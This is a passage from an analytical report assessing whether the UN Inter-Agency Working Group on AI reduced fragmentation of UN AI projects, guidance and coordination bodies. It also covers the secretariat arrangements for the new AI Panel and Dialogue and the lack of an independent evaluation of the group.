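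The three agencies that built the Hub could maintain a directory without a forum of more than 50 organisations. The stronger argument for making the group permanent is its continuing work for governments. But a permanent group can still have outside review. UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans, which coordinate UN work on those subjects, sent progress reports to the programmes committee for the same Vienna session. The AI group could have done the same after leaving the committee's remit.

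### The Panel and the Dialogue

Four parts of the UN share the secretariat work for the two bodies created by resolution 79/325. ITU and UNESCO coordinate the secretariat of the Dialogue, and ODET coordinates that of the Panel. Each side supports the other, and the Executive Office of the Secretary-General helps both. This gives ODET a direct role that it doesn't have in the working group, which only ITU and UNESCO co-chair.

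The Secretary-General's office announced the Panel's forty members in February 2026, and they first met online on 3 March. ITU says it coordinated across the UN system through the working group while helping to set up the Panel and select its members. The group was also a channel for consulting UN organisations about the Dialogue, while the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, consulted governments and others. According to ITU's April report, the Dialogue's first session was scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit, and the Panel's first report was to be presented there.

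The lead agencies have to find the staff because of the instruction to use existing resources. ITU has asked its Council for additional funding for its AI activities as a whole. The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact in 2027. That review would also be a good time to decide whether the working group should keep supporting them and to whom it should report.

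## Whether fragmentation fell: the evidence and the assessments

The Chief Executives Board (CEB) gives no performance metrics in its accounts of the working group, so anyone judging whether the group reduced fragmentation has to rely on figures and documents that UN bodies produced for other purposes.

### Duplicated projects

Success would mean that fewer agencies pay separately for tools that do the same job for the same people. The most visible figures on the subject come from ITU's yearly catalogue of UN projects on AI, which does not measure this duplication. *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2023* (2024) lists 408 projects from 47 UN entities, though ITU has since given the number of projects as 406. The next edition, *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), lists 729 projects from 53 entities.

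Part of the rise comes from six entities, including the World Trade Organization and the UN System Staff College, that reported for the first time. They cannot account for most of it, because the average number of projects per entity also rose, from about 9 to about 14.

Better record-keeping may explain much of the rest. In August 2024 the management committee's task force on AI combined ITU's 2023 edition with lists from other UN bodies and removed duplicates. It counted 716 projects from over 50 entities, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024). Less than four months earlier, ITU had counted 408. The two counts may use different definitions of a project, but many of the projects in ITU's later total of 729 probably already existed. ITU had warned that its catalogue was not exhaustive, and it reprinted the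 previous year's chapters for seven entities that sent no update.

ITU also arranges the catalogue by entity, with no chapter on overlaps. In the 500-page 2025 edition, the Food and Agriculture Organization's projects begin on page 4 and the World Food Programme's on page 477. Readers have to compare the two chapters to find out whether the agencies are building the same thing.

A small invented example shows what a useful measure would look like. Suppose the UN has ten AI projects, and three of them are separate chatbots that answer the same questions for the same farmers. One would have been enough, so two of the ten projects, or 20 per cent, are redundant. A year later there are eighteen projects, which could have come about in either of these ways:

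| | Agencies merge the chatbots | Agencies carry on separately |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots for farmers | 1 | 3 |
| Other projects from the first year | 7 | 7 |
| New projects that repeat nothing | 10 | 4 |
| New translation tools for the same documents | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |
| Redundant projects | 0 (0%) | 5 (28%) |

A catalogue would show the same 80 per cent rise in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to judge carefully which projects do the same job, since two chatbots in different languages may both be necessary. Cost also matters, because one duplicated satellite-imaging system could waste more money than a dozen duplicated chatbots.

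The reviewer would also have to ask why agencies merged or ended a project. The UN's workforce shrank by roughly 12 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and organisations reported reducing cross-cutting work, according to FICSA's *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management*. If the number of AI projects falls in the next few years, budget cuts will be at least as likely a cause as coordination.

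The task force's 2024 study comes closest to direct evidence of duplication. Of the 716 projects, 363 were working tools or applications, and 124 of those served routine functions such as finance, legal work and human resources. Agencies had custom-built 92 of the 124, or about three quarters. Every agency has these functions, so duplicates are most likely among these tools. But the task force did not check whether any two of the 92 did the same job, and some agencies had reasons to build their own. The World Intellectual Property Organization, for example, wanted a speech-to-text service that would keep its recordings confidential.

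The evidence on joint work is limited and does not show whether UN agencies worked with each other more or less than before. The task force reported that nearly 30 per cent of projects had a partner elsewhere in the UN, but it took that figure from ITU's 2023 edition and did not make its own measurement. For the following edition, UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department, gives only the share of projects with any partner, inside or outside the UN. That share fell from nearly 60 per cent to nearly 45 per cent, but the number of projects with partners rose from roughly 240 to roughly 325 because the total number of projects grew so much.

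In its accounts of the working group, ITU names no project that agencies merged or dropped because of it. Agencies do build some things together, such as the open-source advice service that ITU and the Food and Agriculture Organization are providing for small farmers in Lesotho, but ITU does not credit the working group with that service. ITU's 2025 review of its own AI activities, in which staff considered what to end, came closer to tackling duplication. The agency's secretary-general started that review and had the authority to act on it, but nobody has the same authority over the whole UN system.

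The group may still have prevented some duplication without leaving a record. For example, two officials might learn at a meeting that they are planning the same chatbot, and one might drop the idea before it appears in any catalogue.

### Inconsistent guidance

Guidance is fragmented when a ministry or staff member asks two agencies the same question and gets incompatible answers, with no explanation of why they differ. Agencies can publish separate guidance without this happening.

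UN organisations seem to agree on broad values. In October 2025 the Digital and Technology Network, which brings together the UN's chief information officers, discussed "agentic" AI, or systems that can act on their own. Henrietta Ridley of UNICEF told the meeting that fairness, privacy, accountability and human oversight remained essential, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Digital & Technology Network (DTN) 29* (2025). All four are in the working group's 2022 ethical principles, but they are also in many other AI codes, so the agreement is weak evidence that the principles caused it.

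Below that level, each organisation has its own rules. UNICEF has added five principles for agentic AI, which include making an agent's goals visible and requiring human approval for certain actions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote a Responsible AI Framework with staff from 12 departments and outside consultants. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, has separate guidelines and development standards.

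These rules need not conflict, but they can duplicate work. Suppose UNICEF and the IMF both want to buy the same AI agent for drafting documents. UNICEF would assess it against its five principles, while the IMF would run an automated risk screening and then have specialists review it. They could each spend weeks answering much the same questions.

In other areas of administration, the UN already addresses this through "mutual recognition", which lets one organisation rely on another's administrative work without checking it again. In 2024, the task force recommended something similar for AI, a common risk framework with baseline assessments of widely used products. A year later, members of the Digital and Technology Network still saw a need to move from isolated AI initiatives to a coordinated approach. They planned to draft a system-wide strategy on agentic AI by mid-2026, building on existing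 principles for responsible AI.

ITU itself has written as if the basic work still had to be done. Its *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) warns, in a passage on the growth of UN projects, that agencies could duplicate their efforts without "common principles and oversight". The CEB had endorsed common principles three years earlier. Either ITU overlooked them or it thought that principles without oversight were not enough.

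Agencies' guidance to governments also remains divided. UNESCO and the UN Development Programme each have a readiness assessment, and ITU has a third framework. ITU's framework focuses more on how particular sectors adopt AI, so the three are not interchangeable. But when ITU described it to its Council in March 2026, well after the programmes committee had discussed aligning such tools, ITU did not explain how it relates to the other two.

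Training follows the same pattern. The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence lists a UNESCO scheme in which participants from African countries and small island states apply UNESCO's ethics and readiness tools to national problems. In ITU's course "AI governance in practice", which it has also taught in Africa, participants draft five-year roadmaps. An official who took both could finish with a UNESCO assessment and an ITU roadmap, and would have to work out how they fit together. Other schemes have a clearer niche, such as UN Women's AI School for the Asia-Pacific region, which focuses on gender.

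### Overlapping coordination bodies

Here, success would mean that agencies know which body to approach and answer fewer requests for the same information. Several bodies have worked alongside the group:

| Body | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Management committee's task force on AI | A model policy and shared technical capacity for the UN's own use of AI |
| Digital and Technology Network | Information technology across the UN, with a separate community on generative AI |
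| UN Innovation Network | Informal exchange among staff, including a practice group on generative AI |
| UN Group on the Information Society | Follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society |
| Working Group on Digital Technologies | Follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, with a subgroup on AI |
| Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) | Digital technology in general, including support for the new scientific panel on AI |

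Their formal remits differ. For example, the Digital and Technology Network deals mainly with the systems that UN staff use, while the working group's white paper was mostly about governance outside the UN. The task force was temporary and planned to finish in October 2024. But the same few specialists at an agency may have to deal with several of these bodies.

An agency with one AI specialist could easily have described the same project four or five times. The task force's catalogue drew on a survey by the Digital and Technology Network's community on generative AI, ITU's annual report, a list of humanitarian prediction models from the UN's humanitarian office, and the Innovation Network's list of generative AI projects. Some projects were in more than one of these. The working group also surveyed agencies for its white paper.

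The task force recommended a single, standardised catalogue. The Resource Hub, which opened a year later, is close to that and is the working group's best claim to have reduced fragmentation. The time it saves depends on whether the other bodies now use it instead of their own lists, which ITU's reports on the Hub do not cover.

The clearest case of overlap came after the Global Digital Compact. The Working Group on Digital Technologies, which ITU and ODET co-chair, set up six subgroups, including one on AI led by ITU, ODET and UNESCO. By November 2025, this subgroup and the older Inter-Agency Working Group on AI were meeting jointly at regular intervals, according to ITU (2025). The joint meetings spare members a second set of meetings and include ODET, but they fix a problem that had arisen only about a year earlier. Both groups still exist, with nearly the same leaders, and ITU co-chairs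 both as well as the subgroup's parent body.

The Group on the Information Society could soon have a larger role. According to Digital Watch, recommendations in the twenty-year review of the World Summit would add more UN offices to the Group and have it write a joint plan for fitting the Compact's commitments into the Summit's existing programme, to avoid duplication.

The UN therefore has more bodies coordinating AI than it did when the working group began in 2020. Governments, the Secretary-General and the CEB's committees created the newer ones, which suggests that they did not think the working group could do everything they needed.

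### How others have judged the group

The most favourable opinions come from people close to the group. The UN Chief Executives Board recorded strong support for the group among members of the programmes committee. Their view has some value because they had seen the group's work for five years, but many of their organisations also belonged to it. ITU also cites resolutions in which its member states and UNESCO's recognised the group's work. These resolutions show that governments knew of the group and valued it, but they are not assessments of what it achieved.

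The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI was more critical of the system as a whole. In September 2024, almost four years after the working group was created, the Advisory Body found that coordination on AI was lacking within the UN. It argued that many entities dealt with AI governance, but none covered the subject comprehensively, because each had a specific mandate. The last of its seven recommendations was to create an AI office within the Secretariat.

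The Advisory Body diagnosed the UN system and did not evaluate the working group separately. Its proposal for a central office does address a real weakness. ITU and UNESCO each have their own training courses and readiness tools, so neither is a neutral judge of which ones the UN should keep. A central office would have less to protect, but like the working group, it could not make a specialised agency give anything up. Governments did not create an office for AI alone, and ODET has a wider remit.

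Defenders of the working group can argue that fragmentation is largely the result of how governments designed the UN, since member states deliberately gave the agencies separate mandates that a working group cannot merge. That is a good reason for not closing projects or rewriting policies, but a less convincing one for the lack of analysis. The group could have compared the readiness tools or published a list of projects that looked alike without changing any agency's mandate. No treaty prevented this, though the group's members would have had to agree and some might have resisted.

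Requiring agencies to report would be one way to put pressure on them without changing their mandates. Participants in ITU's AI Governance Dialogue in July 2025 urged the UN to set up a system-wide reporting framework on AI governance by 2026, similar to those for climate commitments. Agencies would keep control of their own policies but have to show how they were applying common standards.

Scholars and policy institutes do not appear to have published an assessment of the working group itself in 2025 or 2026. The Tech Policy Press article on ODET, for example, contains no evidence about the group's results.

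### The lack of an independent evaluation

The Joint Inspection Unit, the external oversight body for the whole UN system, would be the obvious evaluator. None of the six reports it issued in 2025 was about the working group. The group is not among the topics for 2026 either, according to the unit's *Report of the Joint Inspection Unit for 2025 and programme of work* (2026).

*Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), a review of UNESCO by one of the Unit's inspectors, reports in its executive summary that poor coordination among headquarters, institutes and field offices leads to duplicated effort within the agency. The summary does not mention the working group, which can do little about such duplication because it works through one senior contact per organisation.

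ITU's accounts of the group cite no independent evaluation, though auditors or evaluators at ITU and UNESCO may have examined it as part of wider reviews. Without an independent evaluation, the group's cost is unknown, including the staff time that more than 50 organisations spent on its meetings and surveys. It is also unclear what agencies would have done if the group had not existed. Some would probably have written AI policies anyway, since the technology was spreading quickly and UNESCO's Recommendation already existed.

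An evaluator could learn a good deal at modest expense. Interviews with the agencies' contacts might identify projects that agencies dropped or combined after a meeting. Comparing AI policies from before and after September 2022 would show how many borrowed from the ethical principles. Subject experts could also check a sample of similar entries from the Resource Hub, which would give a first estimate of the amount of duplication.

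The Joint Inspection Unit's 2026 review of digital transformation could examine some of this, since inspectors plan to look for opportunities for coherence and cooperation among UN organisations. The Unit's reviews can lead to change. After one in 2019, the UNAIDS board agreed to create an independent oversight committee, according to UN Today. But ITU has carried out only 40 per cent of the recommendations it accepted from the Unit's 2017 to 2024 reports, the lowest rate of any participating organisation, while UNESCO has carried out 80 per cent.
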